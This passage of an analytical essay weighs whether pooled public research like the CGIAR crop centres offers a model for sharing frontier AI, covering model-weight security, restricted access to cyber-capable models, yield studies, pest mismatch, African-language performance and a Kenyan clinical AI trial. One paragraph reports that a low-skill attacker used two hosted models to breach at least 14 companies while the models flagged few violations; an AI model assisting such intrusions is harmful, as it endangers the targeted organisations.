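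AI models are harder to control than plutonium, because inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice when some is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could be expected to keep out criminal gangs or disloyal employees. A publicly funded network that held a frontier model would need far better protection than those companies had.

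Control over chips also weakens with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years and 100 in four. Belfield accepts that the scheme would make less sense if better methods allowed developers to build frontier models without vast data centres. Chip controls can delay the spread of an ability, but a bargain over AI would need frequent revision to last as long as the nuclear treaty, which has held for more than half a century.

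### What restriction costs those left out

Opponents reply that security can be a convenient excuse. Dennis and colleagues note that companies may keep their best systems to themselves to gain an advantage over competitors. A company that warns about open models may be right about the danger and still profit from the warning. Anthropic's choice of partners does fit its stated purpose, since many of them maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic also let the American and British governments test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. But it decided for itself which foreign organisations were important enough to receive Mythos.

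Countries outside the process object to having no say in it. The day after the American controls ended, Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) called for an end to "arbitrary, unilateral restrictions" on advanced AI. United Nations University warns that groups of allied countries increasingly decide who may use the most advanced systems and on what terms. Restrictions can also backfire on the country that imposes them. *An Open Door*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that controls aimed at China could make it harder for developing countries to build their own systems and push them toward Chinese suppliers.

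Others think restriction is futile. In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) pointed to the Chinese open model Kimi 2.5, which came out only about two months after leading closed models. Independent testers found it competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. Uren adds that criminals have been able to use hosted models too. A man with little skill used two of them to break into at least 14 companies, and the models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren wants governments to spend less effort on restricting models and more on strengthening their own computer systems.

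Anthropic partly agrees. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. On that timeline, restriction could delay the spread of such models by no more than about a year. Even a few months' delay can be valuable if defenders use the time to repair their software, but Anthropic says that people now find flaws faster than they can check and fix them. Uren's argument is also weaker for biology, where a country cannot protect itself by installing an update.

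The most serious objection to restricting access is that it may leave the excluded countries defenceless. While the American controls were in force, security experts argued that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). When Anthropic first limited Mythos to a group of mainly large American firms, foreign companies feared they would miss vital preparations, according to The Standard's *IMF boss warns global system not ready for AI cyber threats*. The head of the International Monetary Fund said the world could not yet protect the monetary system against massive cyber risks. Anthropic itself thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced defensive tools.

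Other people's access gives excluded countries some protection. If a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, a bank in Nairobi is safer as soon as it installs the update. But perhaps nobody with access to Mythos will ever examine the bank's own payment software, or a tax system that a local firm wrote for the government, and attackers with a strong open model could examine both.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together. Smaller and poorer states could also work together by setting up a shared security team. The team would meet the provider's requirements once, run the restricted model on its members' software and send each member the fixes it needs. The members would never hold the model, but they would have to trust the team with a list of their software's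 weaknesses, and they would need their own engineers to install the fixes.

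## How much of the rise in crop yields pooled research caused

Any plan to copy the crop centres assumes that they worked. After the first centres opened, yields in developing countries grew by about 2 percent a year, more than doubling between 1965 and 2010. In *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research*, Fowler and Coffey, who want donors to fund the centres more reliably, accept that the centres do not deserve all the credit. They add that imagining a world without the centres is enough to convince anyone of their value. Economists have tried to measure the difference the centres made, which is hard because so much else changed in the same decades.

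### Why the credit is hard to divide

While farmers were switching to modern varieties, many also dug wells and bought more fertiliser, often with government help. Grain prices and farm policies changed too. These changes also reinforced one another. Short rice needed fertiliser to reach its highest yields, and it made better use of fertiliser because it stayed upright.

Suppose a farm has the following yields, in tonnes a hectare. The numbers are invented.

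| | Traditional variety | Modern variety |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and little fertiliser | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Irrigation and more fertiliser | 1.5 | 3.0 |

In this example, a farmer gains 2 tonnes by adopting a new crop variety along with other changes, including irrigation. The variety adds 0.2 tonnes, a tenth of the gain, if it comes first, but 1.5 tonnes, or three-quarters, if it comes last. Both figures are correct because most of the gain comes from combining the changes. A plant breeder and an irrigation engineer could each truthfully say that most of the gain would be lost without their contribution.

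The share of the gain that came from breeding then has to be divided among the breeders. When an Indian scientist crosses a line from IRRI with a local rice, both programmes contribute to the new variety, and no formula settles how much credit each should get.

### Comparing crops within the same country

Gollin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the different times at which modern varieties of each crop appeared. By their dating, modern wheat reached countries outside Mexico in 1965. Rice and maize followed in 1966, cowpeas in 1974, barley in 1979, cassava in 1984 and yams in 1990. The centres offered each crop's new varieties to all countries at about the same time, so the date did not depend on how well any one country was governed.

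The data covered yields in 90 developing countries from 1945 to 2010, for 16 crops that the centres had improved and nine minor ones, such as taro and fonio, that breeders had largely ignored. Within each country and year, the study compared crops that already had modern varieties with crops that did not. A drought, a new road or a general fertiliser subsidy should affect both groups, so it should not change the difference between them. If rice yields grow faster than cassava yields after 1966, and cassava yields start to improve after 1984, new varieties are a likely cause.

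In the ten years before each release, yields of the improved crops followed the same trend as those of other crops, which makes it less likely that the improved crops would have pulled ahead anyway. Ten years after release, their yields were 9 percent higher relative to the others, and after 40 years they were 75 percent higher. The gap grew slowly because farmers took time to switch and breeders kept producing better varieties. On average, modern varieties added 1.3 percent a year to yields of cereals, 0.9 percent to roots and tubers, and 0.7 percent to pulses, such as beans and lentils.

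The method removes only what affected all crops alike. If farmers put their new wells and fertiliser mainly into rice and wheat, the extra yield is counted as an effect of the varieties. This is partly fair, since farmers had less reason to buy fertiliser for plants that fell over, but it means that the estimates combine the effect of the varieties with that of the inputs farmers used with them. Field studies that Gollin and colleagues cite typically find that modern varieties yield at least 50 percent more than traditional ones given the same inputs, so the seed itself made a large difference.

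### A country with three crops

Gollin and colleagues then combined the gains for each crop into a gain for each country, weighting each crop by its share of the value of the country's food crops in 1961–64, before the new varieties arrived. Later shares would have been misleading, because farmers planted more of a crop once it had improved.

The table covers an invented country where rice made up half of production, cassava 30 percent and taro 20 percent. It applies the average yearly gains, compounded continuously, up to 2010. An index of 100 is the yield without modern varieties.

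| Crop | Share before 1965 | First modern variety | Years to 2010 | Gain a year | Yield index in 2010 | Share × index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 50% | 1966 | 44 | 1.3% | 177 | 88.6 |
| Cassava | 30% | 1984 | 26 | 0.9% | 126 | 37.9 |
| Taro | 20% | None | – | – | 100 | 20.0 |
| All crops | 100% | | | | | 146.5 |

Modern varieties raised this country's yields by 46.5 percent. A neighbour that grew 10 percent rice, 60 percent cassava and 30 percent taro would have gained only 23.5 percent, although it could get the same seed on the same dates. In the real data, the average gain was 44 percent, and gains ranged from about 14 percent to almost 80 percent, depending on what each country had grown before.

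### From yields to incomes

Gollin and colleagues used these differences between countries to find that the ones whose yields rose most also became richer. They estimate that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per head in the developing world would have been 17 percent, or $1,273, lower in 2010. In the least developed countries, it would have been 19 percent, or $392, lower. Over the whole period, the delay would have cost $83 trillion.

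The invented country illustrates the calculation. If every release had come ten years later, its yield index in 2010 would have been 132 instead of 146.5, about 10 percent lower. The study's estimates imply that the effect on income is the yield effect multiplied by 2.75 and by the share of workers who farmed at the start. If that share was 70 percent, income per head would have been about 18 percent lower.

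Gollin and colleagues explain why a 10 percent loss in yields would lower a country's income by 18 percent, even though farming is only part of its economy. Higher yields freed workers to move from farms to more productive jobs. Families also had fewer children, so a larger share of people were of working age, which accounts for about a fifth of the effect on income.

I would trust the income estimate much less than the yield estimate.

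The multiplier of 2.75 has a 95 percent range of about 1 to 4.5, which would put the loss in the invented country anywhere from 7 to 27 percent. The comparison is also between countries, which differ in more ways than crops within one country do. Before 1965, countries that specialised in rice, wheat and maize were not growing measurably faster than others, and they pulled ahead from about 1975. But many rice-growing countries are in East and Southeast Asia, where export industries also grew rapidly in those decades.

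Alston, Pardey and Rao think highly of the centres but also have doubts about the study. In *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (2020), they suspected that an earlier draft greatly overstated how much higher yields raise incomes. They also thought it gave too much credit to new varieties over fertiliser, water and know-how, and to the international centres over national programmes. That draft put the gain from modern varieties at $14 trillion in 2010. The published version implies a loss of about $17 trillion had the Green Revolution never happened, so the objection still applies.

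Gollin and colleagues call that scenario somewhat implausible, because companies or national institutes might eventually have made the same breakthroughs. They prefer the ten-year delay, but its length is a judgement. With a three-year delay, the invented country would lose about 6 percent of its income instead of 18. A programme of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization had already produced high-yielding tall rices in the early 1950s, which suggests that progress would not have stopped. But colonial research had favoured export crops such as sugar, and few poor countries had large breeding programmes of their own before 1950.

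The calculations also leave out effects on world prices and trade, better health from more food, and environmental damage. The paper discloses that Gollin served on CGIAR's own impact assessment panel while writing early drafts.

### How much of the credit belongs to CGIAR

In a 2024 article in the journal *World Development*, Keith Fuglie and Ruben Echeverria estimated the gains more directly by combining evidence on where farmers used CGIAR-linked technology with estimates of how much it raised productivity per hectare. CGIAR's *New report* (2024) summarises the results. By 2020, farmers in at least 92 countries were using the technology on at least 221 million hectares, and the gains were worth $47 billion a year. The gains from 1961 to 2020 totalled $1,334 billion.

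That works out at about $213 a hectare each year, and is roughly a hundredth of the $5 trillion that Gollin and colleagues say a ten-year delay would have cost in 2010. The studies measure different things, since one values the gains from using the technology and the other is meant to cover every later effect on the economy, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Still, such a wide gap is a good reason not to quote either figure as the value of the centres.

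"CGIAR-related" technology also includes technology that the centres developed with national programmes, and the totals do not separate the partners' shares. CIMMYT's *Agricultural research adds billions of dollars to economy* credits the whole $47 billion to technology "from CGIAR", although the centre's director calls national programmes integral to the work. Many farmers also use modern varieties with no link to CGIAR. JIRCAS's *Economic Impact of CGIAR Crop Improvement Technologies*, a summary by a Japanese research institute, puts the CGIAR-related share at 42 percent of the 447 million hectares under modern varieties. The share is 60 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa but only 36 percent in Asia, where countries now rely more on their own breeders. The overall share would be 188 million hectares, so the figure of 221 million probably also includes land where farmers adopted other methods,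 such as pest control.

Alston and colleagues tried harder to divide the credit. They gathered 203 estimates from 78 earlier studies to find how much each dollar spent on CGIAR had returned, after adjusting for the years between paying for research and benefiting from it. The median return was 9.5 to 1, and a statistical model that allowed for differences between the studies also gave results around 10 to 1.

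As a check, they added up the benefits in nine studies of especially successful projects, which came to $1,783 billion. They attributed half to research and half to other causes such as fertiliser, then credited CGIAR with half of the research share, or $446 billion. CGIAR's spending from 1960 to 2010 was worth $60 billion on the same basis, so the return was 7.5 to 1. Counting only spending by the six centres involved in those projects raised the return to 10 to 1.

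Splitting the credit evenly between CGIAR and national programmes is a convention. Developing countries spent 43 times as much as CGIAR on public farm research, and Alston and colleagues call it "adventurous" to give CGIAR half the credit. But CGIAR would have covered all its costs even if it deserved credit for only 3.4 percent of the benefits in the nine studies. About two-thirds of those benefits come from a single study of rice in South and Southeast Asia. Without that study, the return on all of CGIAR's spending falls from 7.5 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, which is still a good investment.

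Their final check assessed CGIAR and national programmes together, so it didn't have to divide the credit between them. They valued all the growth in farm productivity in developing countries since 1961, credited half of it to public research, and compared the value of that half with the programmes' and CGIAR's combined spending. The benefits were about 7 to 16 times the spending, depending on the years and the interest rate.

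Alston and colleagues warn that such studies tend to be too favourable, because evaluators may pick successful projects, overlook some costs or assume that research brings benefits sooner than it does. The report's sponsor also had an interest in its findings. In the foreword to *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (2020), a short version by the same economists, the SoAR Foundation says it commissioned the work and describes itself as an advocacy organisation for public farm research. Fuglie and Gollin were both on the team that reviewed the work, so the three main estimates come from a fairly small group of researchers, though they are willing to criticise each other in print.

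### Were Indian yields already rising?

Some historians doubt that the new varieties made much difference even in India, the most famous case. The Tufts University researcher who assessed the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA) for IATP summarises their argument. They say that Indian farming was not stagnant before the mid-1960s, and that wheat and rice yields rose little faster afterwards. They consider irrigation the most important input, as the government and foreign donors paid for tube wells across the country. Some of them think the new varieties and fertiliser may have had a negligible effect on hunger, even in the short term.

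The new varieties may have raised yields even though yields were already rising before 1965. Gollin and colleagues also expect that yields would have risen without the Green Revolution, but by about 0.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent. The disagreement is about whether growth sped up. In their data, wheat yields climbed in Mexico in the 1950s, when farmers there got the first improved varieties, and in India only from the late 1960s, after the seed arrived.

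Irrigation is a stronger objection, because wells probably helped wheat and rice more than rain-fed crops. But more wells cannot easily explain why yields of other crops, in many countries, began to rise faster at different times, each after the crop's first improved variety was released. The average result does not depend on India either. When Gollin and colleagues dropped the seven countries that host international centres, including India, the yearly gain for cereals barely changed, from 1.3 to 1.2 percent.

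That last test also limits what we can conclude about India from the cross-country evidence, because an average for 83 other countries could be right even if wells caused most of the rise in India's yields. The historians make a good case that seed alone would have raised yields far less. But their broader claim that modern varieties hardly mattered does not fit the evidence from the rest of the developing world.

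### Judging research by its most famous success

People still talk about IR8 because it succeeded. Anyone who judges public research only by such cases will expect too much of the next project, because they ignore the projects that failed.

CGIAR made slower progress on its less famous crops. IRRI released a modern rice within six years of opening, but the centre responsible for yams and plantains needed 20 years for yams and 30 for plantains, which are sterile and therefore very hard to breed. Yields of sorghum and millet rose only modestly. Scientists in rich countries had already worked on rice, wheat and maize for decades, so the new centres could begin with excellent plants and a good understanding of their genes.

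Good varieties do not always reach farmers, either. In a CGIAR publication, Berber Kramer and David Spielman note that early analyses drew largely on the successes of the Green Revolution, while later research found that many farmers were slow to replace old varieties and seed. AGRA, which could learn from the Green Revolution, aimed to double yields by 2020, but staple yields in its 13 main countries rose by 18 percent over 12 years, according to IATP. That before-and-after comparison does not isolate AGRA's effect. AGRA's record is also better evidence about getting varieties to farmers than about pooled research.

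Almost all the estimates of returns that Alston and colleagues collected are for crop research, where researchers can count hectares and weigh grain. The estimates provide much less evidence about CGIAR's work on forests, fish or farm policy, and no direct evidence about software.

The returns to CGIAR and to developing countries' own public research were too similar to tell apart statistically, so they give a government with a fixed budget no reason to expect more from a dollar sent to an international network than from one spent on its own scientists. Alston and colleagues argue that this similarity is no reason to replace one with the other, because CGIAR's centres and the national programmes did much of the work together.

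A donor deciding whether to found a new network also needs to know how often such networks succeed. Suppose one in ten does as well as CGIAR, returning $7.50 for every dollar, and the other nine return nothing. A donor who funded ten equally expensive networks would then get back 75 cents on the dollar. If one in five succeeded, the donor would get back $1.50. CGIAR's record cannot show which rate is closer to the truth, because CGIAR is a network that survived.

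## Whether frontier technology must be adapted to local conditions

The western corn rootworm cost American maize farmers about $1 billion a year before seed companies developed genetically modified maize that kills it. The African maize stalk borer destroys about a tenth of Kenya's maize every year, but researchers have studied it far less. American maize does not solve this problem. Much of it produces a protein that kills an insect by binding to particular sites in its gut, so a version that kills rootworms may not harm stalk borers.

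In *Inappropriate Technology* (2022), the economists Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry use these two pests to introduce a larger test of whether inventors in rich countries make technology that suits rich countries. Acemoglu later applied this idea to AI. If the idea is right, a poor country can have full access to the best technology and still gain little from it.

### Measuring the mismatch

Moscona and Sastry searched the world's farm patents for the scientific names of 4,951 crop pests and diseases, taken from a database that lists the countries where each one lives and the crops it attacks. Pests found in the United States appeared in 57 patents on average, and other pests in 11. Pests found only in the United States averaged 42, while those found only in India averaged about two.

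For each crop, they calculated how much the pests in any two countries differ:

mismatch = 1 − (pests found in both countries) ÷ √(pests in the first × pests in the second)

Suppose maize has 16 pests in the United States and 9 in a smaller country, and 6 pests live in both. The square root of 16 × 9 is 12, so the mismatch is 1 − 6/12, or 0.5. If the countries shared only 3 pests, the mismatch would be 0.75. Zero means they have exactly the same pests, and one means they have none in common. The formula counts every pest equally, regardless of how much of the harvest it ruins.

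Two countries can have similar pests for one crop and different pests for another. India's wheat pests are slightly more similar to America's than Brazil's are, but Brazil's sugarcane pests are much more similar to America's than India's are. Moscona and Sastry could therefore compare crops within the same pair of countries, much as Gollin and colleagues compared crops within one country. This rules out distance, wealth and general trade relations as explanations.

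The data on varieties come from official registrations in 62 countries. The cotton variety Sicot 53, for example, first appeared in Australia in 1999 and then in Brazil in 2003, which counts as one transfer. Among countries that exchanged any varieties of a crop, a typical mismatch reduced the number exchanged by 30 percent. At the hypothetical mismatch of 0.5, the same estimate implies a reduction of about 45 percent.

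Mismatch mattered mainly when the sending country was one of the crop's top three breeders, and had no measurable effect otherwise. This supports the explanation that varieties suit the places where breeders do the most research. If seed were simply hard to move between unlike places, mismatch would have mattered whichever country sent it. Countries also produced less of the crops whose local pests differed most from those in the leading breeding countries.

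The registrations leave out much of Africa, where many countries do not give breeders legal rights over varieties. Moscona and Sastry therefore also used farm surveys from eight African countries. They estimate that improved seed would be 14 percent more common there without the mismatch. That would raise its use only from about 18 percent of cases to about 20 percent. Most of these farmers must have had other reasons for not planting improved seed.

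### What happened when the research moved

The comparison between crops could still mislead if a country's soil happened to suit the same crops whose pests matched America's. Moscona and Sastry controlled for soil and climate, but they also found a stronger test. In the 1960s and 1970s, the new international centres moved a large share of breeding to places such as the Philippines and Mexico. A rice farmer in another country still had the same soil and pests, but the leading rice breeders now worked somewhere with different pests from before.

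The test covered eight staple crops in 85 low-income countries. By the early 1980s, farmers had adopted fewer modern varieties of a crop where local pests differed more from those around the crop's main breeding centre. Output of those crops also grew more slowly between the 1960s and the 1980s. The pattern appeared in Asia, Africa and South America, but not in Europe, which the centres did not aim to serve. It did not appear in other decades either.

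The foundations did not choose the centres' locations at random, and breeders may have worked hardest on the problems of nearby countries for political reasons. Moscona and Sastry partly dealt with this by comparing countries on the same continent. They also repeated the adoption test with every other country in place of the host country, and almost none showed as strong an effect.

In the 2025 version of their study, Moscona and Sastry estimate that mismatch explains 15 to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries, close to the 15 percent in their November 2022 draft. Their estimate of how much mismatch lowers the world's average productivity has changed more, from 41 percent in the draft that CGIAR summarised in April 2022 to 58 percent by November. That estimate compares the real world with one in which the leading countries study foreign pests as thoroughly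 as their own, and it does not subtract the cost of the extra research.

Even if the higher figure of 20 percent is right, most of the gap between countries has other causes, such as poor roads, little fertiliser or bad policy. Adaptation matters a great deal, but a country with perfectly adapted seed could still have low yields.

### How centres and national programmes divided the work

Moscona and Sastry describe a variety's quality as the product of a general part and a local part. A short, stiff stem helps wheat almost anywhere, while resistance to a particular fungus helps only where that fungus lives. If the two parts count equally, a simple version of their formula is:

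quality = √(general part × local part)

Suppose a variety scores 4 on the general part and 1 on the local part, so its quality is 2. If local breeders raise the local score to 4, quality rises to 4, a gain of 2. If an international centre has first raised the general score to 16, the same local work raises quality from 4 to 8, a gain of 4. Under this formula, better general technology makes local work more valuable.

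The international centres mostly bred crop lines for general use, and national programmes did much of the work of adapting them to local conditions. Breeders improve a crop by keeping seed from the plants that do best, so breeders in Mexico cannot select for resistance to a disease that exists only in Kenya. Shuttle breeding, which grows alternate generations at different sites, exposes plants to more conditions but not to all of them. National programmes therefore had to finish adapting the lines, as they did with IR8 and its relatives.

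CGIAR, which has an obvious interest in saying so, cites this collaboration as a key way to overcome the mismatch that Moscona and Sastry measured. It was only a partial remedy in the first two decades, when modern varieties still spread less in places unlike the centres. One likely reason is that many national programmes had too few breeders to finish the work.

### One wheat for many countries

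Some leaders of the Green Revolution understandably hoped to avoid much of this local work, since one crop variety that suits twenty countries costs far less to breed than twenty varieties. Norman Borlaug, the American who bred wheat for the Rockefeller programme in Mexico, realised that certain spring wheats could grow in several climates. His varieties succeeded in Latin America, India, Pakistan and parts of Africa and the Middle East.

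Marci Baranski, who has written a history of this idea, and Mary Ollenburger criticise it in *How to Improve the Social Benefits of Agricultural Research* (Issues in Science and Technology). They argue that Borlaug's wheat was widely adapted only in the sense that it yielded well at many latitudes if farmers had irrigation and plenty of fertiliser. Breeders had much less success with widely adapted rice, maize and winter wheat. They say researchers expected farmers to make their fields resemble the experimental station, and saw any difference as bad farming.

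Farmers' fields vary widely. In about 2,000 soybean trials on farms in ten African countries, yields differed more from field to field than from country to country or year to year. Some obstacles are also hard to foresee at a research station. A sorghum that ripens a few weeks early may seem ideal there, but on a farm it can attract all the birds in the area. Farmers may reject a high-yielding rice because they cannot thresh it by hand and nobody nearby has a machine.

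Baranski and Ollenburger argue persuasively that the wheat needed irrigation and fertiliser. These made fields in Mexico and India more alike, so farmers and governments had partly adapted the land to the seed. This was often sensible where water was available, but it does not help farmers who depend on rain. Indian breeders also still selected their own varieties from the Mexican lines.

The soybean trials also pose a problem for national programmes. If neighbouring fields differ more than countries do, a variety that suits Kenya on average may still fail on many Kenyan farms. Baranski and Ollenburger want scientists to involve farmers from the start and run more trials on farms. These trials are slower and harder to interpret than those at a research station, but they can reveal problems such as birds.

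### What plays the part of a pest in AI

Like a crop variety, an AI model can fail in conditions its developers did not anticipate. The table gives examples for a medical AI assistant.

| Local condition | How a good model might fail | Would a better general model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Language | It misunderstands a question in Wolof | Yes, if it can learn from enough Wolof |
| Disease patterns | It overlooks malaria in a patient with a fever | Usually, if it knows where the patient lives |
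| Law and official guidelines | It recommends a treatment that national rules do not allow | Partly, but it needs the current rules |
| Missing data | It suggests a test that the clinic cannot perform | Not until someone tells it what the clinic has |
| Weak connections | Its answer arrives after the patient has left | Only if the model can run on a local device |

In the crop formula, general progress never removes the need for local work: a shorter stem does not protect wheat from a new fungus. But a developer that trains a stronger AI model for its American customers may also improve the model's Swahili. General progress then replaces some local work instead of making it more valuable. Anyone planning a network to adapt AI mainly needs to know how often this happens, and researchers have measured it best for language.

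### How fast the language gap is closing

In October 2026, Masakhane, a research community for African languages, reviewed the evidence in its *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). The report found that models did worse in African languages than in those of any other region. On three tasks (recognising languages, sorting texts by topic and answering questions about a passage), OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 77.5 percent in African languages, 87 percent in South Asian languages and 93 percent in those of western, northern and southern Europe.

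A second comparison covered seven tasks in 14 African languages, including Hausa, Amharic and Zulu. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, averaged 67 points in these languages and 81 in English. The gap was only 4 points for identifying what a user wanted (84 against 88), but 22 points for mathematical problems (60 against 82).

One likely cause is a shortage of text. Azime and colleagues examined a widely used collection of more than four billion non-English web documents. Russian documents made up 13 percent of the collection, while documents in all African languages combined made up less than half a percent.

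These models are old, and newer ones do much better. Google's open-weight Gemma 2 averaged 43.5 points in the African languages, while Gemma 3, a model of the same size, averaged 52.6. Their English scores were almost identical. Anthropic has published more recent results for its Claude models on a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, translated by humans into 14 languages. The table gives each score as a percentage of the same model's English score. The data come from the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* and from Anthropic's 2026 update.

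| Language | Best model, October 2025 | Best model, 2026 | Weakest model listed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

The best model's shortfall in Yoruba fell from 21 points to 1.5 in about a year. This is strong evidence that frontier progress can close a language gap quickly without funding from an international network. A donor who had begun a five-year project in 2025 to improve how models read Yoruba would now find most of the work done.

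The exam is a narrow test, though. Answering a translated multiple-choice question does not require a model to write good Yoruba, understand a farmer's speech or know Nigerian law. The 2026 scores also come from models working at their highest effort setting, which costs more. The weakest model on the new list still falls 13 points short in Yoruba, and users with little money are the most likely to choose a weaker model.

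Some of this progress came from deliberate work on languages other than English. When Anthropic announced partnerships in India, it said that AI models still performed better in English and that it had spent six months collecting better training data in ten Indian languages. More than a billion people in India speak these and other official languages, a far larger market than a language with a few hundred thousand mostly poor speakers can offer.

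Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and most lack even the basic translated texts that researchers use to test a model. Azime and colleagues placed only 58 in their top three levels of readiness and the rest in the lowest, "foundational support needed". General progress in AI may be helping speakers of those languages too, but nobody can tell without testing models in them.

### Paying more for the same sentence

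A model that understands a language well can still cost more to use in that language than in English. Providers bill by the token, and the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, breaks many African words into more pieces than English ones. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared translations of the same sentences in 20 African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the typical African language needed 1.88 times as many tokens as English. Text in N'Ko, a West African script, needed 8.9 times as many.

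The health ministry in the earlier example would pay $100,000 a year to rent an open-weight model in English. Switching to another language would raise that to $188,000 if the number of tokens rose by the typical amount, and to $890,000 if the language were N'Ko. The actual increase would be smaller if the treatment guidelines, which make up most of the text, stayed in English.

Falling prices can soon make up for this. If prices fell 17-fold a year, the rate the World Bank reported, then in less than three months the typical African language would cost what English costs today, and N'Ko would in about nine. English would get cheaper too, so the relative disadvantage would remain, but a ministry with a fixed budget cares more about whether it can afford the service than about that gap.

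More tokens also mean slower answers and less room for long documents. Better design helps. Somide found that Google's Gemma 4 had the smallest average penalty of the current systems tested, but it still needed an average of 2.4 times as many tokens for the languages studied as for English. Users cannot fix this without changing models.

### When local data beat a bigger model

A small model trained on local-language data can outperform a well-known product. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a project that gathered text and speech in 40 African languages and used some of it to retrain a Llama model with about one billion parameters. On a standard translation score from 0 to 100, the retrained model reached 46.8 in Twi, a Ghanaian language, while Google Translate reached 31.5. In Yoruba, the model scored 30.9 and Google Translate 21.1. Before the retraining, the model could barely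 translate most of the languages.

Training a model on local languages does not guarantee a good result. Lugha-Llama, a model trained further on African languages, averaged 21 points on the tests in the Masakhane report, while Gemma 2, a general model of similar size, averaged nearly 40. Lugha-Llama also did badly in English, so it may have struggled to follow the tests' instructions. A stronger model with no special training may be more useful than a weak model trained further on local data.

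Specialised systems sometimes still outperform much newer general ones. *AfroScope* (2026) compared tools built to identify African languages with general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, and concluded that the general models were no substitute. Developers use such tools to sort text from the web, so if a tool mislabels a language, the error enters the training data of later models.

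This evidence weakens the case for the hypothetical Hausa speech collection, which would break even only if companies took nearly seven years to match it. The best models almost closed the exam gap in Yoruba in one year, so seven years now looks like a long time for companies to take with any large language. Speech is harder to collect than text, and a public data set would also help local developers. But a network would probably do better to start with languages that companies are likely to ignore and with tests that show where models still fail.

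### Testing an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, treat most of the patients. Penda and OpenAI studied a tool called AI Consult, which reads an officer's notes during a visit and looks for mistakes. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one is a warning the officer must acknowledge before going on.

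The tool ran on GPT-4o, an ordinary American model that Penda did not retrain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adapted the instructions and the design instead. Penda gave the model a summary of relevant clinical guidelines and information about its clinics. The first version ran only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in only about 60 percent of visits. Penda then had the tool check the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed the standard.

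Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Among patients the clinics later called, 3.8 percent in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

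These results are encouraging but open to doubt. OpenAI staff helped write the study. The physicians also judged the care from the officers' notes, which the tool prompted officers to write better, so some of the apparent improvement in care may only reflect better notes.

A later randomised trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 52 officers to receive the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other.

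In the raw figures, failures were slightly less common without AI, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the non-AI group, while another had 90 and 585 respectively. After allowing for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial did not show that the tool helped patients recover. The trial also makes a large benefit unlikely in these clinics.

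Officers with the tool wrote more complete notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The model cost about four cents a patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The saving does not cover the staff who designed and maintained the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases, so better advice alone might not have changed much.

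Penda's clinics were also unusually well prepared. They had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier system of reminders, along with other efforts to improve care, had raised compliance with guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year. A rural public clinic might make more errors for the tool to catch, but it might also lack the computers and internet connections to run it.

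The trial compared an adapted tool with no tool, so it cannot show how much the adaptation contributed. Measuring that would require a third group of officers using the same model without Penda's instructions and design. If they did as well as the officers with the adapted tool, a health ministry could skip most of the local work and buy a general product. Penda's early difficulties suggest that they would not, but many of those difficulties concerned when to interrupt a busy officer, a problem that a clinic in London might also have faced.

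Such a trial would have to be large, because Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. It would also have to be quick, because the results of the Nairobi trial appeared about a year after its last patient enrolled, when much stronger models were available. Penda can replace GPT-4o with one of them without rebuilding the tool, but each time it changes models it would need to check that the new one gives safe advice in its clinics.

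## Who gained from new crops and who was left out

According to FAO tables, modern varieties covered 82 percent of Asia's land under the main food crops by 1998, but only 27 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's. The international centres had offered breeding lines free to both regions. The technology still took decades to reach many of the world's poorest farmers, and some of them may have lost income in the meantime because farmers elsewhere already had it.

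### What breeding added in each region

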